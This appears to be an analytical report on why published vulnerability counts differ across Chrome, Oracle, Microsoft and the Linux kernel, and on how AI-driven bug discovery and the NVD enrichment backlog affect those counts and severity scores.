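Google has not published the share of flaws that AI found, and it did not answer when SecurityWeek asked for the number. Chrome's director of engineering, Doug Turner, credited advances in AI models and Google's investment in them for the "unprecedented scale and speed" of discovery. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a system that uses Google's Gemini models to search most of the browser's code, and it later added other models. Fuzzing also continues to find bugs, and the label "reported by Google" covers both methods.

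The total leaves out some vulnerabilities the AI caught, because the promise to disclose every bug covers only those that reached the main public version. In May, Google's automatic checks blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities in new code before they reached users.

A browser's CVE count depends heavily on how its maker numbers bugs. Firefox 150 would have had about 354 identifiers instead of 41 if Mozilla had numbered its bugs as Google does, and Chrome 150 would have had about 35 instead of 433 if Google had grouped its internal finds as Mozilla does. In *The First CVE Wave*, an analysis for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that Chrome's CVE output in the first months of 2026 was up 563% and Mozilla's 157%. He reasonably suspects AI tools, but warns that AI may not explain every increase. We can learn very little about whose AI works better by comparing the two percentages, because Chrome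 had begun to number its internal finds individually while Mozilla was still grouping them.

### Oracle's 1,449 patches

Oracle, which sells databases and business software, publishes a set of fixes every quarter. Its July 2026 set had 1,449 patches, up from 309 a year earlier. Both figures count patches. BeyondMachines' *Oracle releases July 2025 Critical Patch Update addressing 309 vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the 309 as "new security patches". The number of patches can differ from the number of flaws because one flaw can affect several products.

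Oracle's *July 2026 Critical Patch Update Released* (2026) gives 1,434 distinct CVE identifiers for the 1,449 patches, across 334 products, but Tenable's *Oracle July 2026 Critical Patch Update Addresses 1235 CVEs* (2026) gives 1,235. In *Oracle Critical Patch Update, July 2026 Security Update Review*, written for the security firm Qualys, Ojha (2026) instead reports that 1,235 of the patches, about 86%, are for "non-Oracle CVEs", such as flaws in open-source components that Oracle includes in its products.

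One of the firms has probably misread the number, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if both were right. Oracle's own figure of 1,434 is the better count of distinct identifiers. If Ojha's reading is correct, only 214 patches were for flaws in Oracle's own code. There is some reason to doubt that reading, because Oracle has almost exactly one patch per identifier. A flaw in a shared component often affects many products, so a release made up mostly of such flaws should have far more patches than identifiers, unless single patches also cover several flaws.

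Even if 86% is too high, the total does include flaws in other people's components. Oracle ships the fix for a flaw in an open-source library under the library's own identifier. This matters for judging AI because a volunteer, a rival's AI system or someone else unconnected with Oracle may have found the flaw. Other companies that use the library can also count the identifier, so adding vendors' totals together would count it more than once.

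Oracle's release schedule also changed. The July release is quarterly, although Business Standard calls it a monthly update. Oracle now also publishes smaller sets of patches, called Critical Security Patch Updates, between the quarterly ones. Oracle (2026) reported 481 patches in its April 2026 notice and did not list these smaller updates among its types of advisory, but Oracle (2026) did list them in the July notice, so they probably began between the two. The August update alone was due to contain 945 patches, according to the advance notice from Oracle (2026).

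Extra releases should make the quarterly total smaller if they take some fixes out of it. But the quarterly sets are cumulative, and it is unclear whether fixes from the extra releases count as "new" again in the next quarterly set. It would be fairer to count each of a quarter's patches once and compare the total with that of the same quarter of 2025. The schedule is unlikely to explain most of a nearly fivefold rise, but the wider range of products might explain a good part of it. Oracle's stated reasons include "expanded product coverage" and the broader scope of the quarterly updates.

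Oracle's other reasons are faster engineering and AI that identifies flaws worth acting on, but it does not say what share of the flaws AI found. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Patches Over 1,400 Vulnerabilities With Quarterly Security Updates* (2026) suggests that AI found the vast majority. This appears to be SecurityWeek's own inference, and it would be hard to confirm without knowing who found the flaws in the open-source components.

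### Microsoft's 622 or 642 identifiers

Microsoft counts CVE identifiers. Its release notes for 14 July 2026, which a Windows forum reproduced as *July 2026 Security Updates* (2026), list 622 "Microsoft CVEs". Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026) gives the same total, as does the security firm Rapid7, according to Tarre's *Microsoft patches 622 flaws, including SharePoint bugs* (2026).

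Business Standard gives 642, without explaining the difference. Its article mentions events of 21 July, so it appeared at least a week after the release, and it refers to what Microsoft disclosed "in July". Microsoft most likely published another 20 identifiers later in the month. If so, 622 covers one day's release and 642 covers the month up to the article's publication.

Third-party components cannot explain the 20. Microsoft's Edge browser is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and the release notes list 428 "non-Microsoft Chromium CVEs" separately from the 622. Including them would have raised the total to 1,050. Google assigned these identifiers, presumably most of them for Chrome 150, and Microsoft republished them to inform Edge users of the flaws. Anyone who adds Google's 433 to a Microsoft total of 1,050 will therefore count several hundred flaws twice.

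Security firms also sort the release differently. Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* counted 575 patches and 479 advisories, 1,054 items in all, close to Microsoft's 1,050. Sophos seems to have counted about 50 of Microsoft's 622 identifiers as advisories. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) gives "at least 570" and may have left out a similar group.

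Some of these could be flaws in cloud services, which run on Microsoft's own computers. Microsoft fixes these flaws itself, usually leaving customers nothing to install, but still gives them CVE identifiers. CSA Singapore's *July 2026 Monthly Patch* (2026), a government list of the critical flaws in the release, includes one in Microsoft Entra, an online service for managing user accounts. A company that numbered only the flaws its customers had to patch would report a lower total for the same work.

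Microsoft's year-on-year comparison is the cleanest of the four. NT Compatible's *Microsoft July 2025 Security Updates* (2025) gives 130 for July 2025, also counted in Microsoft CVEs, so the total grew almost fivefold. This reflects a rise in discoveries only if Microsoft was equally willing to publish the flaws it found internally in both years, and Chrome's example is a reason not to assume that.

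Microsoft attributed the growth to AI-aided discovery, according to Krebs on Security. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Releases July 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates to Fix 622 Vulnerabilities* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's national incident-response team, more cautiously attributes only part of the growth to AI. Neither source gives a percentage for AI's share, and Microsoft declined to comment to Business Standard.

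| Vendor and release | Published total | Unit | Distinct CVE identifiers | Share the vendor attributes to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | Bugs found with Claude Mythos Preview | 3, shared with 45 other bugs; 41 in the whole release, later 43 | All 271, which is about 77% of the bugs in the original advisory |
| Google, Chrome 150 | 433 | Security fixes | About 433 | Not given; 401 (93%) were internal finds by any method |
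| Oracle, July 2026 | 1,449 | Patches, including third-party components | 1,434 according to Oracle; 1,235 according to Tenable | Not given; AI is one of several reasons |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | 622 on release day; 642 in Business Standard | Microsoft CVE identifiers, including cloud services | 622, plus 428 republished from Chromium | Not given; AI is at least part of the reason |

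## Why does the Linux kernel receive thousands of CVEs a year?

The Linux kernel receives thousands of CVE identifiers a year because its developers assign one to every fix that they think might matter for security, even if nobody knows how to exploit the bug. They began doing this in February 2024, when the project became a CNA. Before then, the kernel received four to six a week, according to heise online's *Linux*, or roughly 200 to 300 a year. In 2024 it received 4,325, according to *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026), an article by the IT services company noze.

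### Why the kernel developers took control

According to the Linux kernel documentation, people had often assigned CVE identifiers to the kernel "in inappropriate ways and for inappropriate reasons", and the kernel's developers had tended to avoid the system. But outsiders kept pressing for identifiers, and some individuals and companies kept abusing them, so the developers decided to control the assignments themselves.

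Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases and belongs to its CVE team, described Linux becoming a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) as part of a trend among open-source projects. Slashdot's *Linux Becomes a CVE Numbering Authority (Like Curl and Python)* quotes him as saying that projects become CNAs so that no other group can assign identifiers without involving them. The kernel team now treats any identifier that another group assigns to a supported kernel version as invalid, and tries to have it withdrawn.

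In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, Jones (2024), a member of the CVE team, describes another problem with the old system. Many companies that ship their own version of the kernel copied only the fixes that had CVE identifiers. They assumed this kept their customers safe, but they missed hundreds of other fixes relevant to security.

Some people suspected the team wanted to flood the CVE system until everyone gave up on it. In a 2019 talk, Kroah-Hartman had mentioned requesting an identifier for every kernel patch as a way to "burn down" the system. Jones denies that this was ever the plan and says the team keeps assignments to a minimum.

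The kernel team quickly became one of the largest CNAs. In December 2025, LWN (2025), a news site for Linux developers, quoted Kroah-Hartman as saying that the team had gone from nothing to third place in 2024 and first place in 2025. By February 2026, he ranked it second.

### From a fix to an identifier

Most CNAs start with a report of a flaw, but the kernel team starts with a fix. According to Kroah-Hartman's *Linux CVE assignment process* (2026), kernel developers make about nine changes an hour and mark the bug fixes so that others can copy them into the stable releases, which mainly receive fixes. The CVE team reviews only these marked changes, about 30 a day. If an important fix wasn't marked, someone will probably ask later to have it copied into a stable release, and the team will see it then.

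Kroah-Hartman, Jones and Sasha Levin are the team's three core members. They review the fixes separately, and each lists the ones they think deserve an identifier. Kroah-Hartman reads the fixes in an email program. Another member asks large language models (LLMs) about each fix and checks their answers. The third searches for telltale text and also reviews fixes manually. A fix gets an identifier if at least two of the three choose it. If only one does, but an outside reviewer agrees, the team reviews it again.

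Software then turns the fix into a CVE record, taking the description from the message the developer wrote with the change and adding the affected files and versions. The team usually publishes the record one to two weeks after the fix appears in a release, which gives users time to update first.

The team doesn't cover versions of the kernel that the developers no longer support. A company that introduces a flaw through its own changes to the kernel has to provide the identifier itself.

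Anyone can tell the team that a fix has nothing to do with security, but according to the documentation, the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel have the final say. According to heise online, the team had withdrawn about 100 of its first 3,375 identifiers, or 3%. Critics, including some kernel developers, thought many of the rest were also unjustified.

### What counts as a kernel vulnerability

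The kernel's CVE team assigns identifiers to fixes for crashes that users can trigger, memory-handling mistakes, leaks of secret data and ways around security checks, among other bugs. It leaves out fixes that only improve performance and fixes for bugs that no user can trigger.

Kroah-Hartman also leaves out bugs that lose or corrupt data. He thinks they deserve identifiers, but reads the CVE Program's definition as excluding them. Jones, however, lists data corruption among the problems he looks for. The members seem to use slightly different criteria, so it makes sense that a single vote isn't enough.

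Some kernel CVEs are for warnings. When the kernel detects a problem it can recover from, it normally logs a warning and carries on. Some operators turn on an option called panic_on_warn, which stops the computer at once in case the problem gets worse. Kroah-Hartman says that a few billion embedded devices and many servers use it. Anyone who can trigger a warning on these machines can shut them down, so the kernel team treats every such warning as a vulnerability. He says the number of kernel CVEs would drop greatly without the option, and in his slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* he now advises people to turn it off.

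The main argument for this broad policy is that the kernel controls everything else on a computer, so "almost any bug might be exploitable", and that when a bug is fixed, often nobody can tell how it could be exploited. The developers also don't know how people use the kernel. Jones points out that a bug may be unreachable on one device but trivial to exploit on another, and that an attacker may combine a minor bug with others in a larger attack. The team therefore doesn't try to pick out the severe bugs.

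This is a reasonable reading of the CVE rules, which favour assigning an identifier when in doubt. But the kernel team is in doubt about a large share of what it reviews, whereas most CNAs have only a few doubtful cases. It also has only three people to resolve those doubts, at about 200 fixes a week.

Even so, the team does not assign a CVE to every bugfix, although the documentation can give that impression. Jones calculated in 2024 that 863 of 16,514 changes, or about 5%, had received one. That percentage probably understates the share of fixes that receive a CVE, because the changes run from Linux 6.7.1 to 6.8.9 and so seem to include all the ordinary development work that went into version 6.8.

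Kroah-Hartman's figures for early 2026 are about 60 CVE identifiers a week out of about 210 fixes, so about 29% of fixes get one. His slides for *Linux in the Land of LLMs* give 100 identifiers a week and 50 changes a day in the stable releases for 2025, which is also 29%. Some of those identifiers may belong to older fixes, so the true share could be a little lower.

### Two kernel records

CVE-2025-38556 is a bug in the kernel code that handles keyboards, mice and similar devices. According to its description, reproduced in OSV's *kernel security update* (2026), a fuzzer called syzbot found that the kernel could hit an error when converting a 32-bit number into one with no bits. Such a conversion should never happen, but a badly made device might report that one of its data fields has zero size. The developers changed the conversion function so that it returns a sensible result instead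 of crashing.

The description doesn't mention an attacker. Someone might be able to crash a computer by plugging in a device built for the purpose, which could matter on a public terminal but probably wouldn't on a server in a locked room.

CVE-2025-38201 describes a bug in the kernel's firewall code that could trigger a warning by requesting too much memory when enlarging a table. The developers fixed this by limiting the table's size. The full record, in a database page for CERT-FR's *CERTFR-2026-AVI-0291* (2026), has no severity score and describes no effect other than the warning. On a machine with panic_on_warn enabled, the bug might let a user shut down the system. On other machines, the main effect would be a few extra lines in a log.

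The second record also lists seven fix commits, because the developers applied the same repair to seven lines of kernel versions. The team correctly assigned one identifier for all of them. One problem can also receive several identifiers, since the documentation says that solving a problem may take many fixes that build on one another, and ideally each would have its own identifier. The number of identifiers can therefore exceed the number of underlying problems.

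### How the numbers grew

The kernel's yearly totals are hard to compare because the team also assigned identifiers to old fixes. Kroah-Hartman (2024) reported that the team had assigned 977 identifiers by May 2024, but only 435 were numbered 2024. Most of the others came from an older database called GSD, and he wrote that the team still had much work left. heise online reports that assigning identifiers to old fixes was a requirement of becoming a CNA. So the jump in 2024 came from both several years' worth of fixes and a broader definition of a vulnerability.

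| Period | Kernel CVE identifiers | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | About 200 to 300 a year | 4 to 6 |
| 2024, from the first assignments on 20 February | 4,325 | 96 |
| 2025 | About 5,200, at the rate Kroah-Hartman gives | 100 |
| Early 2026 | – | 60 |
| 1 to 23 July 2026 | 481 | 146 |

The figure for 2025 is uncertain. noze gives only about 50 identifiers a week, which would mean that output fell sharply in the year the kernel took first place. Kroah-Hartman's figure is closer to the source and fits better with the recollection of Meissner (2026), who works on security at the Linux distributor SUSE. Meissner put the team's output in 2024 and 2025 at more than 4,500, apparently for each year.

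A count of fixes per kernel version avoids the problem of old fixes, because each fix belongs to the version that first contained it. In late August 2026, Kroah-Hartman published a slide with these counts ahead of his talk at the Kernel Recipes conference. A report from the Linux news site Phoronix, reposted on a forum as *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), gives an average of about 500 per version from 6.9 to 6.19. The count passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with version 7.2.

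Other reports of the slide differ on the count for the latest version. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) gives 1,500 for 7.2 and says the number was nearing 2,000 by 1 September. All three reports rely on the same slide, so none is independent confirmation of the others.

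But the lower end of the slide's range does match the rate Kroah-Hartman gave in February. A new kernel version comes out every eight or nine weeks, so 500 identifiers per version is about 60 a week. At 1,500 to 2,000 per version, the team would assign around 175 to 235 a week. The 481 identifiers in the first 23 days of July work out to about 146 a week, which is somewhat lower, but the team was still working through a backlog at the time.

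### The complaints of July 2026

The team published 432 of those 481 identifiers between the morning of 19 July and the afternoon of 20 July. Schaumann (2026), a system administrator, raised the matter in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a post to the open-source security mailing list oss-security. He argued that people could no longer decide one by one which kernel fixes to install. He would have preferred to update every machine each week, but said that practical constraints kept preventing it.

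Gutmann (2026), of the University of Auckland, asked whether the team was engaging in "malicious compliance", which means following a rule so literally that it becomes a nuisance. He joked that the batch might contain one security problem and hundreds of corrected typos. He later explained that he had gleefully borrowed the phrase and did not mean it as criticism, as he could see arguments on both sides.

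Nurpmeso (2026) wasn't sure that one kernel fix addressed a real vulnerability, and suggested it might be better to call the problem a hardware quirk. Some notebook hardware restarts itself every 10 to 15 minutes under a certain workload, and the fix makes the kernel reject network traffic earlier while this happens. Still, he thought large numbers of CVEs were inevitable for such a huge body of code.

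Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that the batch was a backlog. The fixes had waited in a public review queue for weeks while he was at conferences and on holiday, and he had found time to go through them at the weekend. LWN's *Quotes of the week* had quoted him announcing an earlier large batch, of 160 kernel identifiers, on one day in December 2025.

He also argued that the total greatly overstates the work for any one user. Each kernel record lists the affected files, so a company can automatically discard the records for files it doesn't use. This leaves about 10% of the records on a normal system. His February post puts the share slightly higher, at ten of 60 identifiers a week. The developers still prefer that users install every stable release, and he pointed out that Android manages this for billions of devices.

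Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but was speaking for himself, defended the policy. He said the team does not assign CVEs to typo fixes, but when it can't be certain whether a bug is a vulnerability, it presumes that it is. He added that AI is becoming very good at turning minor bugs into usable attacks, which makes this presumption more reasonable than before. If he is right, a strict CNA's decision that a bug is harmless may not stay correct for long.

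Companies that distribute Linux had mostly adapted already. Meissner said the volume was not new and SUSE had greatly increased its automation to handle it. Haxby (2026), who used to work at Oracle, thought the number of identifiers mattered less than whether a product had a smooth way to install updates.

The most detailed response came from Alsawaf (2026), a kernel developer at the distributor CIQ. He had Anthropic's Claude models sort all 481 identifiers published since 1 July, for about $192. The cheaper models set aside 214 after reading basic information about each one, then another 204 after reading the code changes. A stronger model examined the remaining 63 in depth, dropped 36 and tried to refute its own conclusions about the other 27. Alsawaf highlighted nine and judged that none was an emergency for Linux users in general.

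Some of the nine are serious for the people they affect. CVE-2026-53360, for example, could let someone who controls a virtual machine on certain AMD processors take over the host computer. At the other extreme, the models classified CVE-2026-53345 as a false warning of no use to an attacker.

The other 472 identifiers may still be valid, because Alsawaf was looking for fixes that companies should install immediately, which is a much higher standard than being a vulnerability. The models gave "already fixed upstream" as a reason to dismiss some flaws, including one that could let an attacker gain greater control of a host computer. Being fixed doesn't indicate how severe a flaw is, because the kernel team normally waits for a fix before it assigns an identifier. The models also made mistakes, and later checks overturned two findings that earlier checks had rated as serious.

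### What a kernel identifier shows about an AI system

If an AI system is credited with a kernel CVE, the kernel developers accepted a fix for the bug, and normally at least two members of the CVE team thought it might affect security. This is much better evidence than a candidate that nobody has checked. But it doesn't show that anyone could exploit the bug, which many projects would want to know before assigning an identifier.

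Stenberg estimates that roughly one in twenty AI-prompted bugfixes in curl led to a CVE record. If the kernel team treats AI finds like other fixes, 100 of them would yield about 29 CVEs in the kernel, compared with about five in curl. The comparison is rough because the kernel figure covers only fixes that developers judged worth copying into stable releases, while Stenberg's covers bugfixes of every kind. Still, a company could raise its CVE total considerably by pointing its system at the kernel instead of curl.

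Kernel CVEs are more useful for comparing two AI systems that both work on the kernel, since the same small team judges all the fixes by roughly the same standard. Even then, the totals need some information about severity, because the firewall warning and the escape from a virtual machine each count as one CVE.

### How much of the 2026 rise comes from AI

The timing suggests that AI is responsible for much of the rise. In a March interview with The Register, reposted as *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (2026), Kroah-Hartman said that AI-generated reports had suddenly improved about a month earlier. The number of identifiers per version first jumped with Linux 7.0, released that spring.

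The number of reports also grew. According to a developer's comment reposted as *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. The number then rose to around ten a week because of AI-generated junk. In 2026 it reached between five and ten a day, and most of these recent reports were correct.

The number of bug reports doesn't translate directly into a number of CVE identifiers, however. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* recounts a warning from Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, that if one person finds a bug with AI, a hundred others have probably found it too. Those hundred reports should still lead to one fix and one identifier, so duplicates inflate the kernel's CVE total less than they inflate a count of reports.

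A change in policy is a less convincing explanation. The team seems to have relaxed its voting rule. In 2024, a fix needed all three votes to get an identifier straight away, and fixes with two votes went to a second review. By February 2026, two votes were enough. But the team was still assigning only about 60 identifiers a week then, so the new rule alone can't explain the later jump.

Changes in review effort are harder to rule out. One member of the team uses LLMs to select fixes, and better models may recognise security problems that he would once have overlooked. In that case AI would be raising the count without finding new bugs. The need for a second vote limits this effect, but the other members may also have become more inclined to vote yes. Counting the fixes in each version would help. If they tripled along with the identifiers, people probably found more bugs, whereas a steady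 number of fixes would suggest that the team had become less selective.

The backlog explains why 432 CVE identifiers appeared in two days, and it would distort a chart of identifiers per month. But it doesn't explain why version 7.2 contained at least three times as many fixes with CVE identifiers as the versions released in 2025.

If the kernel would have continued to receive about 500 identifiers per version without AI, then AI would account for roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of the 1,500 to 2,000 identifiers in Linux 7.2, or between two thirds and three quarters. This estimate would be too high if the team has become less selective. Linux Magazine credits AI with discovering more than 2,000 bugs per version, but that figure includes the 500 or so that the kernel was already getting before the jump. Phoronix describes most of the additional bugs as low-priority flaws, often in old or obscure code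 for hardware that few people still use.

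## What did the National Vulnerability Database backlog do to the counts?

The backlog at the NVD left tens of thousands of CVE records without the severity scores, product codes and weakness types that NIST used to add. It did not affect the number of published identifiers, because the NVD copies every record even without this data. But counting only the critical flaws an AI system has found, or only those in one product, requires data that is often missing. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add this data to every record.

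### What the analysts add

An NVD analyst starts with the references in the CVE record, then searches the internet for other public information. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the analyst labels the references and chooses a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list. The analyst then adds a CVSS score if the record has none, and lists the vulnerable products and versions as CPE codes. A colleague checks the result before the NVD publishes it.

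A CVSS score comes from a fixed set of questions. Version 3.1 has eight, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into the score, which is "high" from 7.0 and "critical" from 9.0.

The product codes take the longest. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) estimates that scores and product codes together take 80% of the analysts' time on a record. NIST maintains the only dictionary of these codes, and the work is slowest when a product isn't in it yet. Some suppliers try to write their own codes, but even large ones get the format wrong, and NVD analysts have to redo the entries.

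AI has added to the work on product codes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, blamed growth in the number of codes largely on discovery tools based on large language models. He may have meant that these tools find flaws in products nobody had catalogued before.

### How the backlog grew

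The NVD's analysts work for a contractor. NIST knew by July 2022 that it would need a new contractor before February 2024, because a larger company had bought the existing one, making it ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST did not replace it in time, and CISA, which had provided about half of the NVD's funding in the 2023 financial year, did not renew its support. The contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped.

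NIST awarded a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The backlog held about 13,000 records at the start of June. The Office of Inspector General calculated that NIST would have had to process 6,200 records a month to meet that deadline, and it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The new analysts were not fully trained until November. By the end of 2025, the backlog had passed 27,000 records.

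CISA started its own enrichment project, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, but NIST did not use its data until March 2025 because the NVD's system could not show that the data came from someone else. In June 2025, NIST decided to stop scoring records that already had a score, but its analysts were still duplicating some scores in December.

NIST accepted the inspector general's recommendations but called the report unfair. Its lawyers said the report didn't mention cuts to NIST's laboratory budget or that the lapse coincided with widespread use of AI and a surge in discovered flaws. AI does little to explain how the backlog began, because that happened when the analysts stopped working, well before AI companies were announcing CVE totals. AI better explains why NIST has had trouble catching up since, although submissions also grew for other reasons, such as the Linux kernel team's broad policy.

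### Did NIST enrich 87% of the records from 2025?

NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. CNAs published 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so NIST appears to have enriched about 87% of that year's records.

But some of the 42,000 may have been older records from the backlog. If NIST cleared all the older records, the 27,000 still waiting at the end of the year were all from 2025, and NIST enriched only about 21,000 of that year's records, or 44%. The true share is probably between 44% and 87%, which is as narrow a range as these totals allow.

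NIST reports that it enriched 45% more records in 2025 than in its best earlier year. *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026), an analysis for a company that sells enrichment data, puts the increase at 130% because it compares 2025 with 2024, when enrichment had stopped for months. Both figures can be right, and they imply about 18,000 enriched records in 2024 and about 29,000 in the best year before 2025.

### The policy of April 2026

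On 15 April 2026, NIST announced that it would stop trying to enrich everything. Submissions in the first quarter had been almost a third higher than a year earlier, and it did not expect the growth to stop. It now gives priority to three groups of records:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
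- flaws in "critical software", as defined by a 2021 presidential order

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists what the order covers, including operating systems, web browsers, security products and remote access tools. Libraries qualify only when software of these kinds depends on them to run.

NIST aims to enrich flaws in the CISA catalogue within one business day. The Office of Inspector General checked 226 flaws that entered the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025 and found that NIST had taken longer than one weekday for 34% of them.

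NIST still lists all other records but gives them the status "Not Scheduled". According to NVD, this means that there are currently no plans to enrich the record, either because it is outside the priority groups or because NIST lacks the resources. Users can request enrichment of a particular record by email. NIST also gave this status to every record in the backlog that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026, which made the backlog much smaller even though nobody had enriched those records.

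The new status is easy to misread in downloaded data because it still appears as "Deferred" in the NVD's programming interface. NIST had already marked many records "Deferred" in 2025, and in April 2026 it began moving those to another status, "Modified After Enrichment". A chart of "Deferred" records that runs through April 2026 would therefore combine two groups.

NIST also stopped routinely providing its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. It may still add a score if someone asks or if the CNA's score clearly doesn't fit the public information.

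Bos examined the first two months of the new policy. CNAs published 13,441 records in that time, excluding those they later rejected, and NIST gave priority to at most 8,342 of them. NIST had analysed about half of all the records (6,759) and given 20% (2,645) its own severity score. Many of the other 80% had a score from the CNA or CISA. Bos's company benefits if NIST's data looks incomplete, but his figures broadly match what the policy should produce.

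### Which counts still work

The backlog does not affect the total number of published CVE identifiers or the number credited to a company that lists its identifiers, because neither count requires a score or a product code. It does affect counts that filter the records by either one.

Suppose an AI system is credited with 100 CVE identifiers, 40 of which deserve a severity score of 7.0 or higher. Sixty of the records have a score, including 24 of the 40 serious ones. A search for high-severity CVEs therefore misses 16 of the 40 serious flaws.

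Someone who reports that 24 of 100 flaws were serious is counting the 40 unscored flaws as not serious. Dividing 24 by the 60 scored records gives the correct share, 40%, but only because serious flaws are equally common among the scored and unscored records in this example. In practice the searcher can't know that, and the true number of serious flaws could be anywhere from 24, if all the unscored ones are minor, to 64, if all are serious. If someone scores them all a year later, the system's total rises from 24 to 40 even though it has found nothing new.

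Product counts have a similar problem. In the two months Bos studied, NIST added product codes to 6,755 records, so a search by those codes would miss about half of the records CNAs published. Every CVE record has to name an affected product, so researchers can search by name instead, but two CNAs may write the same product's name differently.

The gaps affect some AI systems more than others. Operating systems and browsers are on NIST's priority list, so most of the flaws an AI system finds in the Linux kernel or Firefox should have product codes. Very few of the flaws found by a system that searches obscure WordPress plugins may have them. In a comparison that relies on NIST's codes, the second system would look less productive even if it had found just as many flaws.

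Counts of weakness types depend on who assigned the type. The NVD uses a shortened version of the CWE list, while a CNA can choose from the full list. NIST's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* gives the example of a program that writes outside the memory set aside for it, which the NVD may call an "out-of-bounds write" and the CNA a "heap-based buffer overflow", a narrower type. NIST treats the two as a match, but a search for only one term would miss records that use the other.

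### How far the kernel team and NIST agree

A NIST programme checks how well each CNA's scores match NIST's own. It takes up to 40 of the CNA's latest scored records and compares the answers to the eight CVSS questions for each, giving up to 320 comparisons. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026), the Linux kernel team and NIST gave the same answer in 274 of 320 comparisons, or 85.6%.

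The kernel team and NIST agreed on all eight answers for only 17 of the 40 flaws. Their disagreements on the other 23 greatly change the count by severity. Under the CVSS formula, the kernel team's answers make 37 flaws high and three critical, while NIST's make 21 high, 19 medium and none critical.

The two teams' scores for CVE-2026-22990 show a typical disagreement. The kernel team scored it 7.5, judging that someone could crash the computer over a network without an account. NIST scored it 5.5, judging that the attacker would already need access to the machine. For CVE-2026-22988, both agree that the attacker needs access, but the kernel team scored it 7.8 because it judged that the attacker could steal and alter data as well as cause a crash. NIST scored it 5.5 because it considered only a crash possible.

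The kernel team's score was higher in all 23 cases. This is surprising, because NVD policy is to assume the worst when information is missing or sources conflict, which should raise NIST's scores. The kernel developers know the code better, but they say they often can't tell how someone could exploit a bug. It isn't clear whose scores are more accurate.

Scores from the kernel team are also fairly new. Nossum (2024), in proposing a guide for rating kernel flaws, wrote in March 2024 that the team provided no assessment of its CVEs. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 04/03/2026* (2026) covers only 13 flaws, with 73.1% agreement. The small number suggests that very few kernel records had scores from both NIST and the team, although the team had published thousands. By the end of April there were enough records for a full set of 40, and agreement was 85.6%, the same as in June.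 But 30 of the 40 flaws in the June comparison were already in the April one, so the two results are far from independent.

The 40 flaws may not be typical of kernel records either, since NIST no longer routinely scores a flaw that the CNA has scored. NIST may have scored some of them because a user asked about them or because an analyst doubted the team's score.

Other CNAs differ from NIST by different amounts. Agreement was 79.1% for Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Canonical Ltd. as of 07/03/2026* (2026), and 79.4% for SUSE in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for SUSE as of 07/10/2026* (2026). These percentages don't rank the CNAs by accuracy, since Canonical's set includes flaws with identifiers from 2020 and SUSE's includes some from 2022, while all the kernel flaws in the June comparison have 2026 identifiers.

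Some disagreement is probably unavoidable. The Office of Inspector General had pairs of its cybersecurity specialists score 69 flaws, with each person working separately. The two specialists agreed on all eight answers for only eight of the flaws (12%). NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and check each other's scores, so they are presumably more consistent. But *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) found cases where a single CNA gave different ratings to flaws with identical descriptions and weakness types.

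### Filling the gaps from other sources

The simplest substitute for a NIST score is the CNA's own. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVE records were including scores, according to the Office of Inspector General. Because this is a share of organisations rather than records, a few large CNAs that leave out scores could still leave many records without one. NIST officials worried that CNAs might give biased scores but gave the inspector general no evidence of it.

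CISA's Vulnrichment adds scores and weakness types where the CNA has left them out, but never overwrites the CNA's data. It stopped adding product codes in December 2024, partly because they took so long, so it can't repair product counts for newer records. CISA quickly assesses every record, then looks further mainly at flaws that an attacker could exploit automatically or use to gain total control, or that have a working attack or demonstration. A count that fills its gaps with CISA's scores will therefore tend to add serious flaws and leave out minor ones, which makes the average flaw look worse than it is.

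Companies such as Bos's sell more complete data, which can suit a business that needs to know what to patch today. The data is less useful for checking an AI company's claims if outsiders can't see how the seller arrived at its scores.

Mixing these sources is reasonable for getting the best available information about one flaw, but it causes problems in a chart covering several years because NIST's role changed several times.

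| Period | Records that NIST scored itself |
|---|---|
| Until February 2024 | Nearly all |
| February 2024 to May 2025 | Those its analysts reached, while thousands waited |
| June 2025 to mid-April 2026 | Mainly those without another score, with exceptions |
| Since 15 April 2026 | Mainly priority records without another score |

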